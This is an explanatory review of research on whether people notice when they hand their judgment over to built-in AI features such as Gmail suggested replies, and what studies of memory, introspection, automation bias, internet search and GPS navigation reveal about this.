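# How to detect cognitive offloading to AI that users do not notice

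## What is unnoticed cognitive offloading, and what is ambient AI?

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People do it with shopping lists, calculators and maps, and they usually know they are doing it. Offloading is unnoticed when a person's judgment contributes less to the result than that person believes. Email, search and navigation software now has built-in AI that often helps before anyone asks, which gives people fewer occasions to notice that they are offloading.

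Gmail, which has 3 billion users, shows some of them Suggested Replies, ready-made answers that one click turns into a draft. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, gives the example of an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. The software drafts an answer in the user's own tone, which the user can edit before sending. According to Fortune (2026), the AI works from the user's past emails, including their usual greetings and sign-offs. If the user accepts a draft that says yes to cake, changes a few words and sends it, they would probably say a week later that they had chosen the cake. They may have thought about dessert and found that the suggestion matched, or they may never have thought about dessert at all, and the email would be the same either way.

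People can mistake an AI's ideas for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again and, for each one they remembered, said whether they had found the idea alone or with AI. They were right about 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, but only 37.7% of the time when the idea came from the AI and they had written the sentence. In the second case, they claimed the AI's idea as their own more often than not. They also overestimated how well they had done.

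When the AI had supplied both idea and sentence, accuracy was back up at 79.3%. So the user who sends a suggestion untouched may remember quite well where it came from, and the one who rewrites it is more likely to get it wrong. (A memory test a week later can't show what people believed while they were writing, which is a harder thing to measure.)

### Why offloading is often sensible

The standard definition of cognitive offloading is narrower than the everyday idea. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes a task's information-processing requirements to reduce cognitive demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to make out a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

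There is nothing wrong with cognitive offloading in itself. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* describes the habit as about as old as the human brain. It includes using hand gestures and pen and paper as well as the internet. Offloading helps because working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about, fills up quickly. Popular Science's *How documenting everything changes your brain* describes how a written note frees it for other things. A person who lets a reliable calculator do long division loses very little.

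But even deliberate offloading depends on some self-knowledge. People decide when to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and those judgments can be wrong. Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* lists both points among the main findings of Risko and Gilbert's review. For example, someone who overrates their memory might set no reminder and miss an appointment.

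Risko and Gilbert's examples also all involve an act, such as tilting one's head or typing a reminder, which gives the person at least a chance to notice the offloading. But a suggested reply is already there when the user opens the thread. AI also takes on work that older tools could not, such as summarizing, coming up with ideas and making decisions. Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that AI has begun to reach things people thought of as cognitively their own.

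### Exercise, ability and belief

Discussions of this subject often conflate three questions: whether a person is exercising judgment on a task now, whether they could still do the task without the AI, and what they believe about both. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Sam Gilbert, Risko's co-author, told Pillay that he doubts AI will cause widespread loss of skill. He accepts that technology distorts incentives but is not convinced that it changes basic abilities. Maps, he says, reduced people's incentive to memorize routes but left their capacity to do so intact. Whether he is right about navigation is an empirical question, but the distinction between using a skill and having it holds either way. A person can stop using a skill long before losing it, so a test without AI will show only whether they still have the skill, not whether they normally use it.

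The user with the aunt could answer the email unaided, but it is unclear whether they used that ability. An experienced bookkeeper who knowingly lets software sort the receipts exercises no judgment over the sorting, but has no false belief about it. A trainee in the same office might check every entry carefully and still be unable to sort the receipts alone.

The awareness gap is the contribution a person believes their own judgment made, minus its measured contribution. If a manager believes that 80% of a hiring decision was their own and the measured figure is 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A person with a gap of zero may be offloading a great deal but knows it. The gap is negative when people give the AI credit for their own work, as some participants did in a study by Zindulka and colleagues. When participants had come up with the idea and the AI had written the sentence, they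 correctly named the source of the idea only 64.0% of the time.

Misjudging one's own ability is a separate error from failing to notice offloading. Someone can know exactly how much they rely on a navigation app and still be wrong about how well they would find their way without it.

The believed contribution is fairly easy to find by asking the user. The measured contribution is harder to find, but a workable approach is to test how much the result depends on what the AI suggested. If the user would have sent "bring pie" just as readily if the AI had suggested it, their judgment added almost nothing to the choice of dessert, however much they polished the wording. If they would have corrected it, their judgment did contribute, even though the email they sent matches the suggestion they got. Telling these cases apart takes many replies or many people, because a single email doesn't show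 what the user would have done with the other suggestion.

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of unnoticed offloading. Fortune reports an internal Google figure that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write, a tool that drafts text from a prompt, accepted the AI's suggestion. Those users may have read the suggestion closely and agreed with it, or they may have barely read it.

### What makes AI ambient

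Ambient AI works in the background of other software or devices and offers help that nobody requested. The term is already common in medicine. Connect Care's *Ambient AI*, a page from the clinical records system in Alberta, Canada, uses it for AI that supports users without explicit commands, for instance by documenting a conversation automatically. In *AI has left the chat*, the psychologist Gloria Mark (2026) writes that people knew they were adopting the internet and smartphones, whereas AI increasingly arrives inside products they already have and prompts them without being asked. Her own example is a sleep-tracking ring. On mornings with a high score, she assumed she had slept well and powered through the day, even if she felt off. She now waits until evening to check her score.

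Ambient AI can be defined as AI that acts without a request from the user. Often the user never clearly accepts what it does, and many products don't label it as AI. *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI* similarly forecasts that generative AI will identify users' needs by itself, so that people step in only to explore or adjust what the system does in exceptional situations.

Few products meet all of these conditions, and they fail them in different places.

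| Example | What the user did not request | What counts as accepting | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary above search results | The summary; they wanted results | Reading it | Usually |
| Autocomplete | The next words | A keystroke, or typing on in the same direction | Rarely |
| Route choice in a navigation app | The ranking of routes; they gave only a destination | Driving off | Rarely |
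| AI-written clinical note | The choice of what to include | Signing the note | The clinician normally knows |

Gmail's features vary in how ambient they are. Help Me Write needs a prompt, so it is hardly ambient. A suggested reply appears unasked but takes a click. The summary at the top of a long thread, which Google has made free for everyone, appears without a prompt or a click. A reader who relies on it may never learn that it left out a question further down. Users who want none of these features have to opt out (HotHardware, *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make*, 2026). *You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) reports a UK survey in which most people thought that avoiding AI had become difficult or impossible, though some deliberately limited their use.

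### Do people recognize the AI they use?

People often don't realize that they are using AI. Semafor reported on a survey of 4,000 US adults that Gallup published in January 2025. Interviewers asked people whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, which products they had used from a list that included Siri, Google Maps and Instagram. Nearly everyone had used at least one product with AI in it, and 64% did not realize it. The survey is almost two years old, and the figure may well be lower now.

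A much larger study, *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026), looks at what people write unprompted. Kraishan collected 1,484,633 reviews from January 2024 to January 2025 of 422 popular free apps, 200 with AI features and 222 as controls, and searched them for 74 terms, such as "machine learning" and "smart reply". Only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI, although 47.4% of the apps had AI features.

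Kraishan calls this an "awareness gap", but it differs from the gap defined above because it doesn't measure what users think they contributed. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because one is a share of reviews and the other a share of apps, and we wouldn't expect reviews of apps without AI to mention it. It's fairer to compare the two groups of apps. 23.7% of reviews of apps with AI mentioned it, compared with 0.8% of reviews of the control apps. The monthly share of all reviews that mentioned AI rose from 8.3% to 14.7% over the study period.

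The remaining reviews of AI apps, about three quarters, don't mention AI. Someone who complains about the price of a subscription may still know that the app runs on AI, and Kraishan accepts that only interviews or diaries could distinguish users who didn't know from those who didn't think it worth mentioning. The word search was also loose, since it included "smart", which appeared in 15.2% of the reviews counted as mentioning AI. Kraishan identified the AI apps from their descriptions, release notes, news coverage and developers' announcements, so the controls would include any app whose maker never announced its AI, which is the kind of app where users are least likely to notice it.

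The paper's other main claim is that people rate apps lower when they notice the AI, and that the AI itself does no harm. AI apps averaged 3.28 stars and control apps 3.87. With the full set of statistical controls, the difference reversed to about 0.4 stars in favor of the AI apps. However, controlling for whether a review mentioned AI only shrank the deficit from 0.59 to 0.48 stars. The reversal came after Kraishan added further controls, such as review length and the number of reviews per app, which have no obvious connection with noticing the AI.

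Even a perfect measure of whether people recognize AI would not measure unnoticed offloading. A driver may not know that Google Maps uses AI but still know that the app picked the route. The Gmail user may know that AI drafted the reply and still feel that the decision about the cake was theirs.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

Two further terms describe what people do with AI output. The older is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and check it too little. Researchers in aviation and healthcare identified it long before current AI. Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which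 a language model swayed physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything".

Omission errors matter a good deal for ambient AI because the person receives nothing to accept or reject. The nurse would have had to notice that there was no alert.

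The newer term, cognitive surrender, comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They add AI, as an external System 3, to the division of thought into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They call it offloading when a person keeps reasoning and uses the AI's answer, and surrender when the person glances at the problem and adopts the answer as their own without verifying it. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person doesn't engage with the problem at all. They use "automation bias" for specific errors and "surrender" for a broader habit of dependence.

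Shaw and Nave use "offloading" more narrowly than Risko and Gilbert do, to mean only strategic delegation. Risko and Gilbert's broader sense also includes surrender. The broader sense is more useful for studying awareness, because calling delegation strategic already assumes that the person knew about it.

Shaw and Nave note that surrender can be the best choice when the system has a better record than the person. People can also surrender knowingly, as when a student copies an answer from an AI. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own, but they did not ask their participants about this. They scored surrender from the answers alone, counting anyone who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong and gave its answer. A participant who worked through the puzzle and found the AI's faulty explanation convincing would therefore count the same as one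 who never read the puzzle.

Shaw and Nave's participants also chose whether to open the chatbot, and Zindulka and colleagues' participants used one in a sidebar, following instructions about when to use it. In most experiments on AI and judgment, people likewise used a chatbot deliberately and knew that they had, so applying the results to ambient AI requires inference. Ambient AI may be worse, because people who lose track of an idea they requested may lose track more easily of one that simply appeared. But people who open a chatbot want an answer and may be readier to accept it than someone whose email program interrupts with one, and a three-word autocomplete suggestion replaces less of a person's thinking than a full solution does.

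## Why might people not notice that they have stopped judging?

People are often wrong about what led them to a choice, even when no AI is involved, so they might stop exercising judgment without noticing. The task may also carry on so normally that nothing seems to have changed, or people may mistake outside knowledge for their own, or think they understand the work because it feels easy. These explanations could all apply to the same person, but they predict different results, so experiments could tell them apart.

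### People have limited access to the causes of their judgments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

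Nisbett and Wilson (1977) concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain their choices using general ideas about what causes such choices, much as a bystander would. Their explanations will be right if the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, and will probably be wrong otherwise.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss an older experiment that is closer to the case of an AI suggestion. In 1931, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room. They typically then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint,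 a weight twirling on a cord, and all of these people credited it and denied that the real hint had helped. They had seen the cord swinging but didn't connect it with their idea.

People also make the opposite mistake of reporting an influence that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no measurable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Someone might similarly credit an AI with influence it never had.

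The stocking experiment has drawn much criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that people probably weren't choosing by position. Shoppers usually look at items from left to right. If they prefer each new item as long as it is no worse than the last, they will end up with the right-most of four identical pairs. They would then be correct to say that they had judged quality and that position hadn't influenced them. Newell and Shanks compare this to a renter who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the renter. To show that shoppers were unaware of what influenced them, the interviewer would have needed to ask about comparing the pairs in order.

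In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher adds that people choosing among identical stockings have no good reason for their choice, so any reason they give will be wrong. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about choices people make for actual reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision process, when introspection should be judged by whether they know the process itself.

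These are good objections, but offloading can still go unnoticed, because people can know their own reasons without knowing that a different suggestion would have given them different ones. The Gmail user might think "everyone likes cake", send the reply and later report that thought accurately, even if they would have thought "everyone likes pie" had Gmail suggested pie.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against Nisbett and Wilson, from five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, the reported weights correlated with the actual weights, calculated from the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 in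 the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other people, who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, were worse at identifying the weights, so the original participants probably weren't just inferring them from their own behavior. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. More importantly, the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which hardly anyone does while answering email. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses the possibility that people miss their own mental processes through inattention, as they can miss a visible object. If so, instructions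 to pay attention could make people unusually accurate. Morris and colleagues also found that people's scores on questionnaires about their own introspection did not predict their accuracy, so a user's sense of knowing their own mind is weak evidence that they do.

To test this mechanism with AI, researchers could randomly vary the AI's suggestion, measure how far it shifts users' answers, and ask the users to estimate that shift. Outsiders who saw the same screens would estimate it too. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, users should be no more accurate than outsiders, and both groups should overlook influences that seem trivial, such as the order of the options. If the results of Morris and colleagues also apply to AI use, users should be clearly more accurate.

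### The task continues after the thinking has stopped

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI can leave a skill unused while the task that once exercised it goes on. Someone who gives up surgery for two years knows that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant may not. The paper imagines an assistant that would nudge instruments into place, suggest which tool to use and complete parts of the procedure. The surgeon might take each successful operation as proof of their own skill and never consider how well they would find their way through difficult anatomy without help. Similarly, a radiologist whose AI highlights abnormalities might still feel highly capable while getting worse at distinguishing ones that look alike or at spotting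 subtle ones.

This paper is theoretical, and its authors knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Their closest evidence comes from pilots who had spent most of their careers flying with heavy automation. The pilots' manual control was rusty but largely intact, while they had become much worse at keeping track of the plane's location and of what to do next. This supports the idea that people can lose the thinking skills a job requires while they keep doing it, but it doesn't show that the pilots were unaware of the loss.

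Macnamara and colleagues focus mainly on skill, but their reasoning applies at least as well to whether someone is exercising judgment now. If a radiologist stopped searching scans before looking at the AI's marks, their reports that day would be about as accurate as before. The AI's mistakes would eventually give some sign of the change, but a missed tumor may not be discovered for months, and even then people may not connect it to the original reading.

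How easily people notice the change probably depends on whether they answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. A radiologist who records an opinion first can compare it with the AI's each time, and would notice if they kept missing things that the AI found. That comparison isn't possible if they see the AI's marks first. If this explanation is right, people who commit to an answer first will have a smaller awareness gap, even if they use the same AI just as often.

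People may not notice that they have lost a skill because they still do the task, now with AI. Researchers could test this by comparing radiologists returning from a year's leave with others who spent the year working with AI, and asking both groups to predict their scores on an unaided test. If continuing to do the task hides the loss, the AI users should overestimate their scores by more, even when both groups have lost the same amount of skill. If both groups overestimate equally, something else is responsible.

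### People mistake outside knowledge for their own

Most of the evidence for this mechanism predates AI chatbots and concerns internet search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine experiments in 2015 in which people first answered questions such as "Why are there leap years?" Some had to look up the answers online, and others could not use the internet. They all then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. According to a summary from the University of Florida, ratings rose even when the searches found nothing.

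That last result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory, because a person who finds no answer has no outside knowledge to mistake for their own. Searching may make people feel knowledgeable in general, whatever they find.

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, tested the confusion more directly in eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, participants answered ten general knowledge questions either alone or with Google. The Google users got more right, but they also became more confident in their own memory, agreeing more strongly with statements such as "I have a better memory than most people" (quoted in Reynolds, 2021, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*). In a later experiment, participants predicted their scores on a second test without Google and then took it. Those who had used Google on the first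 test expected to do better than the others but did not.

People who search online may feel more confident in their abilities partly because they see the answer before they can find out that they don't know it. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes two experiments that gave participants a chance to find out. Those who had to write down their own answer before searching were less confident in their abilities than ordinary Google users, although they could look everything up too. When the researchers delayed search results by 25 seconds, the extra confidence disappeared completely. These results suggest that the extra confidence doesn't come only from feeling good about getting many answers right.

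Using Google made people more confident in their memory on questions of medium difficulty, but had no effect on easy ones. On hard questions, it raised only their predictions of future scores. Reynolds relays the explanation that people can usually tell whether they know the answer to a very easy or very hard question. If the same is true of AI, people should misjudge their own contribution most on tasks they might have managed alone, which would include a lot of ordinary office work.

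In the final experiment, people answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They later saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said where each answer had come from. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to claim that they had known an answer they had looked up. This result comes closest to unnoticed offloading because participants were wrong about where specific answers came from, not just too confident overall. But remembering facts is a different kind of task from deciding whether to hire someone.

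The findings may not carry over to every kind of AI. People who use a search engine rate their own abilities more highly, but in the two experiments of *Mind or Machine?*, people who got information from a conversational digital agent did not. An agent with humanlike features may even have lowered their ratings. A conversational assistant seems to remind people that the answer did not come from them. Ambient AI, such as autocomplete and automatic summaries, often involves no conversation, so people may be more likely to confuse its contributions with their own than they would a chatbot's, though this is a guess.

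Researchers could test this mechanism by varying how quickly a suggestion appears, or by asking users for a rough answer first, and then checking whether users later remember the source correctly. Going by Ward's results, both a delay and a first attempt should help. If the problem is confusion about sources, clearly labeling each piece of AI text should help too.

#### The Google effect

The best-known research on search and memory addresses a slightly different question. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) ran four experiments on the Google effect, the tendency to forget information that one expects to find online. In one, people who thought the computer would save the trivia statements they read remembered fewer of them. In others, people tended to remember where a statement was stored better than the statement itself. People also took longer to name the color of computer-related words such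 as "Google" after difficult trivia questions, which the researchers took as a sign that hard questions make people think of computers.

Attempts to replicate the color-naming result have failed. A project that repeated 21 prominent social science experiments could not reproduce it in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports another failed attempt, which followed the original researchers' advice on method. The memory results have more support. Schooler and Storm reproduced the effect of saving, but only among people who had already seen that saved information would stay available. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence* describes experiments in which researchers deliberately made the save feature fail, and people who had relied on it remembered very little. In *Google effects on memory*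 (2024), Gong and Yang pooled 35 studies and found that frequent searching is associated with changes in how people process and remember information.

Even the results that hold up are evidence of offloading and don't show that people fail to notice it. The experiments measured what people remembered, not what they thought they had contributed. Someone who saves a file in order to forget its contents may be aware that they are offloading.

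### Easy work feels like understood work

Psychologists use the word fluency for how easily information comes to mind or how easily a person can take it in. AI output is usually fluent, and people may treat that ease as a sign that they understand the subject. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, studied search engine features that display an answer instantly, and found that easier retrieval made people more confident in the knowledge in their own heads. Macnamara and colleagues expect something similar from AI. They argue that it will improve learners' performance and make tasks feel easier, and that both will make it harder for learners to judge their own skill. (Whether people can accurately report how much effort they put in with AI is a separate problem.)

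Macnamara and colleagues draw on Messeri and Crockett, who describe three "illusions of understanding" that AI may encourage. People may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. They may also think the AI is objective, and forget the biases of its developers and training data. The second illusion is especially relevant to ambient AI. A manager who picks the best of three suggested replies may feel that they thought the matter through, even if the reply they would have written was not among the three.

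Some evidence suggests that ease alone does not explain confidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Reading a ready-made explanation is presumably less work than finding one, so if only ease mattered, the readers should have been more confident. In another study, described by KQED, searchers also learned less than people who just read the information on a screen. Looking for an answer may make people feel they worked it out themselves. If so, a summary that appears unasked might inflate confidence less than a chatbot answer that the user had to request.

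Ward's 25-second delay makes it hard to tell fluency from confusion about sources, because it makes retrieval less smooth and also gives people time to search their memory. Labeling an explanation as AI-written could separate the two. The label should correct a student's false belief that they came up with the explanation, but the student could still overestimate how well they understand it. Researchers could also make the same content harder to read, for instance with a clumsier layout. If ease is the cause, people should then rate their understanding lower, even though their scores on a test without the text might not change. Having them explain the material from memory would show whose confidence was justified.

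### Do people notice and say nothing?

All of these mechanisms assume that people don't know they have stopped judging. The rival view is that they do know, and either don't care or don't say so. The Gmail user might readily admit that they never thought about dessert, which would make this ordinary offloading. A label saying that AI wrote the draft would make no difference to such a user, but it might help someone who hadn't noticed.

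It is harder to rule out that people notice they have stopped judging but don't say so. Employees may not want to tell an employer that software did their thinking, and participants in experiments may not want to look lazy. In choice blindness experiments, where researchers secretly replace what someone chose, some participants may notice the swap and keep quiet. Newell and Shanks's criteria for a good measure of awareness include that it should not be affected by people's wish to look good, and that people should be asked at the time or as soon afterwards as possible. Timing can make a large difference. In one experiment they describe, Lagnado and colleagues asked people after each prediction how much they had relied on each piece of information, and the answers closely matched the reliance shown by their predictions. Some people who seem unaware may therefore have noticed and then forgotten.

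It is hard to tell whether people noticed an influence, partly because researchers judge awareness by what people report. Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that an unconscious influence therefore produces the same data as a thought that people had but could not report. So does a thought they would rather not report, unless the experiment gives them a reason to be honest.

Direct evidence on whether people notice their reliance on AI and hide it is hard to find. Ward's experiments offer some indirect evidence against such hiding, because people who had used Google predicted high scores on a test they were about to take without it. Anyone who knew that Google had supplied their answers had little to gain from predicting a high score, since they would be proved wrong within minutes. But people in a trivia experiment have much less to hide than an accountant whose firm bills clients for professional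 judgment.

An experiment could help show whether people fail to notice that they rely on AI or notice but don't admit it. Researchers could measure how much each person's answers depended on an AI's suggestions, then ask all participants to estimate that dependence. Half would be paid for accuracy and promised that no employer would see the result. This group's estimates should be much closer to the truth than the others' if people had known all along, but payment should change very little if they hadn't noticed.

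## What does research on GPS show about lost skills?

People have used GPS long enough for researchers to study whether people who hand over a mental task also lose the skill behind it. As mentioned earlier, Sam Gilbert thinks maps gave people less reason to memorize routes but left their capacity to do so intact. The evidence on GPS partly supports him. People often learn less about a place when GPS guides them through it, but nobody has shown convincingly that they get worse at finding their way without it. Researchers know even less about whether people would notice such a loss.

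### What turn-by-turn guidance takes over

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two main ways people find their way around a new place. They can learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another and build a mental map, which depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also handles memory for events. Or they can learn a series of turns, such as left at the pharmacy and then right at the bridge, which depends on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits. Learned turns are enough for a daily commute, but someone with a mental map can also work out a detour when a road is closed.

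GPS can do most of the work of navigating. According to *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load*, it works out where the user is, plans the route and announces each turn. The driver can then follow the turns much as they would on a route they had learned, without having to learn it. In a brain-scanning study that Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people moving through a film simulation had less activity in the hippocampus when they were told where to turn than when they chose for themselves.

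Other GPS features replace less of a person's own navigation. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that looking over a route before leaving is a lot like reading a map, and that traffic estimates supply information that no mental map contains. The 249 people they surveyed said they used GPS for time and traffic estimates more often than for anything else. Hours of GPS use are therefore only a rough measure of offloading, because a driver may leave the app running all the way to work just to hear about accidents.

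### Fifty drivers and a three-year follow-up

The best-known evidence that GPS weakens navigation skills comes from Dahmani and Bohbot's study of 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They interviewed the drivers about their GPS habits over the years, estimated each person's lifetime hours of use, and then gave them two navigation tasks to do on a computer, without GPS.

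In the first task, the drivers stood at the center of a virtual maze with 12 paths, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. They saw two neighboring paths at a time and learned which one had an object at the end. They could learn where the object was relative to the landmarks, or learn a habit, such as going left when they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbor. Drivers who had learned the object's location could still find it, but those who had learned to go left might now take the wrong path. The second task used a maze with eight paths. Afterwards, the drivers drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

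Drivers who had used GPS more over their lifetimes did worse on five of 11 measures, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26. They did worse when the paths were first re-paired, drew poorer maps, relied less on a mental map, and noticed and used fewer landmarks. GPS use accounts for about 4% to 7% of the differences between people on these measures. It had no clear link to the other six, including how quickly people learned each maze. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier for a harmful effect to count as significant. None of the five correlations would be significant in a standard two-sided test, which requires about 0.28 in either direction for 50 people.

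Thirteen of the drivers returned about three years later for an unplanned follow-up. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three measures. The correlations were −0.68 for the second round of re-paired paths, −0.52 for map drawing and −0.32 for the number of landmarks used.

These links look much stronger than the first set, but with only 13 people the estimates are imprecise. The interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true link could be nearly perfect or almost absent, and one or two unusual drivers could have changed the result. GPS use was linked to map drawing and landmark use in both stages of the study, but the results for re-paired paths differed. In the full group, heavier users did worse on the first round and not clearly worse on the second, while in the follow-up this pattern was reversed. All 13 had used GPS during the three years, so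 the study can't show how people change without it. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions and call for a larger study.

### What happens when researchers decide who uses GPS

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to use GPS or to do without it. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes with GPS, with a paper map, or from memory after an experimenter had shown them the way. At the end of each route, the GPS group pointed back to the start and drew the route less accurately than the group that had been shown the way.

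Later experiments have given mixed results. In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled the data from 18 of them. Six experiments compared how well people knew an area after exploring it with or without GPS. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. In one of the two experiments where they did better, they could keep using GPS during the test. Across experiments and surveys, GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the surroundings. Its correlation with wayfinding, often tested with GPS still on, was 0.07 (interval −0.28 to 0.41), so the average effect could be harmful, helpful or nil. Miola and colleagues rated more than two thirds of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

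Most of these experiments tested people on a route they had just taken. A tourist who follows GPS from the station to the hotel may be unable to sketch the route, but might have learned it easily without GPS. Failing to learn one route doesn't show that the tourist has lost any skill.

To find a loss of skill, researchers would have to change people's habits for months and then test them without help. The nearest attempt is *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses…* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018). For three months, 17 people used smart glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others walked around without GPS. Everyone navigated a virtual city before and after the three months. The GPS group's navigation did not get worse, and they got better at pointing back to where they had started, but only while a GPS-like map was on the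 screen.

Gilbert would expect this result, but it only weakly supports his view. The GPS group walked or cycled with the glasses on for an average of only about 15 hours, far less than the time people spend using phone navigation over years of driving. With 33 participants, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect. Participants also weren't randomly assigned. Those willing to wear the device joined the GPS group, and those who already wore glasses went into the other group. The researchers also report weaker connections between the hippocampus and some other brain regions in the GPS group, but they ran at least 60 comparisons for each side of the brain without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they call this analysis exploratory.

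Whether directions are spoken or visual may matter too. In *Navigating by Design*, Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025) randomly assigned students to receive spoken directions, visual directions or both during a simulated drive. Those who only heard directions later remembered better where to turn and the order of what they had passed, perhaps because they had been free to look at the road. No group drove without guidance, so the experiment can't show whether people remember a route as well with spoken directions as with none.

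### Does GPS weaken navigators, or do weak navigators use GPS?

A link between heavy GPS use and poor navigation has two obvious explanations. People who stop practicing may lose the skill, or people who get lost easily may rely on GPS more. Topete and colleagues note that both could be true, since a nervous navigator who always uses GPS gets little practice and has no chance to become less nervous.

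Dahmani and Bohbot argue for the first explanation. If poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, they say, the heaviest users should have rated their own sense of direction as worse, but the correlation between lifetime GPS use and self-rated sense of direction was only 0.07. This rules out only the possibility that people chose GPS because they thought they were bad at navigating. A driver who keeps missing exits but blames the road signs might also buy a GPS. Besides, self-ratings were a poor guide to skill in this sample. They had no clear link with any result in the eight-path maze, and in the other maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes on the re-paired paths.

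The larger recent studies raise doubts about whether there is much of a link between GPS use and poor navigation. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested about 820 American adults with Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map, close it and steer a boat to a series of checkpoints. Earlier research found that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. Participants who more often relied on GPS did no worse in the game. The sample was large enough to detect an effect smaller than those reported for the Montreal drivers.

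The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both used nearly the same questionnaire on how often people rely on GPS, and in Montreal its scores were linked to only two of the 11 measures. Most of the Montreal findings came from lifetime hours of GPS use, which Yavuz and colleagues did not ask about. The tasks also differed. The game displays a map at the start, while the Montreal drivers had to work out the layout from inside the maze. GPS may affect how well people build a mental map from scratch but leave them able to follow a map they have seen.

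Two other studies don't clearly support either side. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) showed 108 students a street view of a building and had them find it on an overhead map. Students who felt more dependent on GPS were no slower or less accurate. But when Topete and colleagues had 61 people learn the layout of a virtual campus, those who felt more dependent did worse (a correlation of −0.34). Participants' scores were not significantly linked to how often they said they used turn-by-turn directions.

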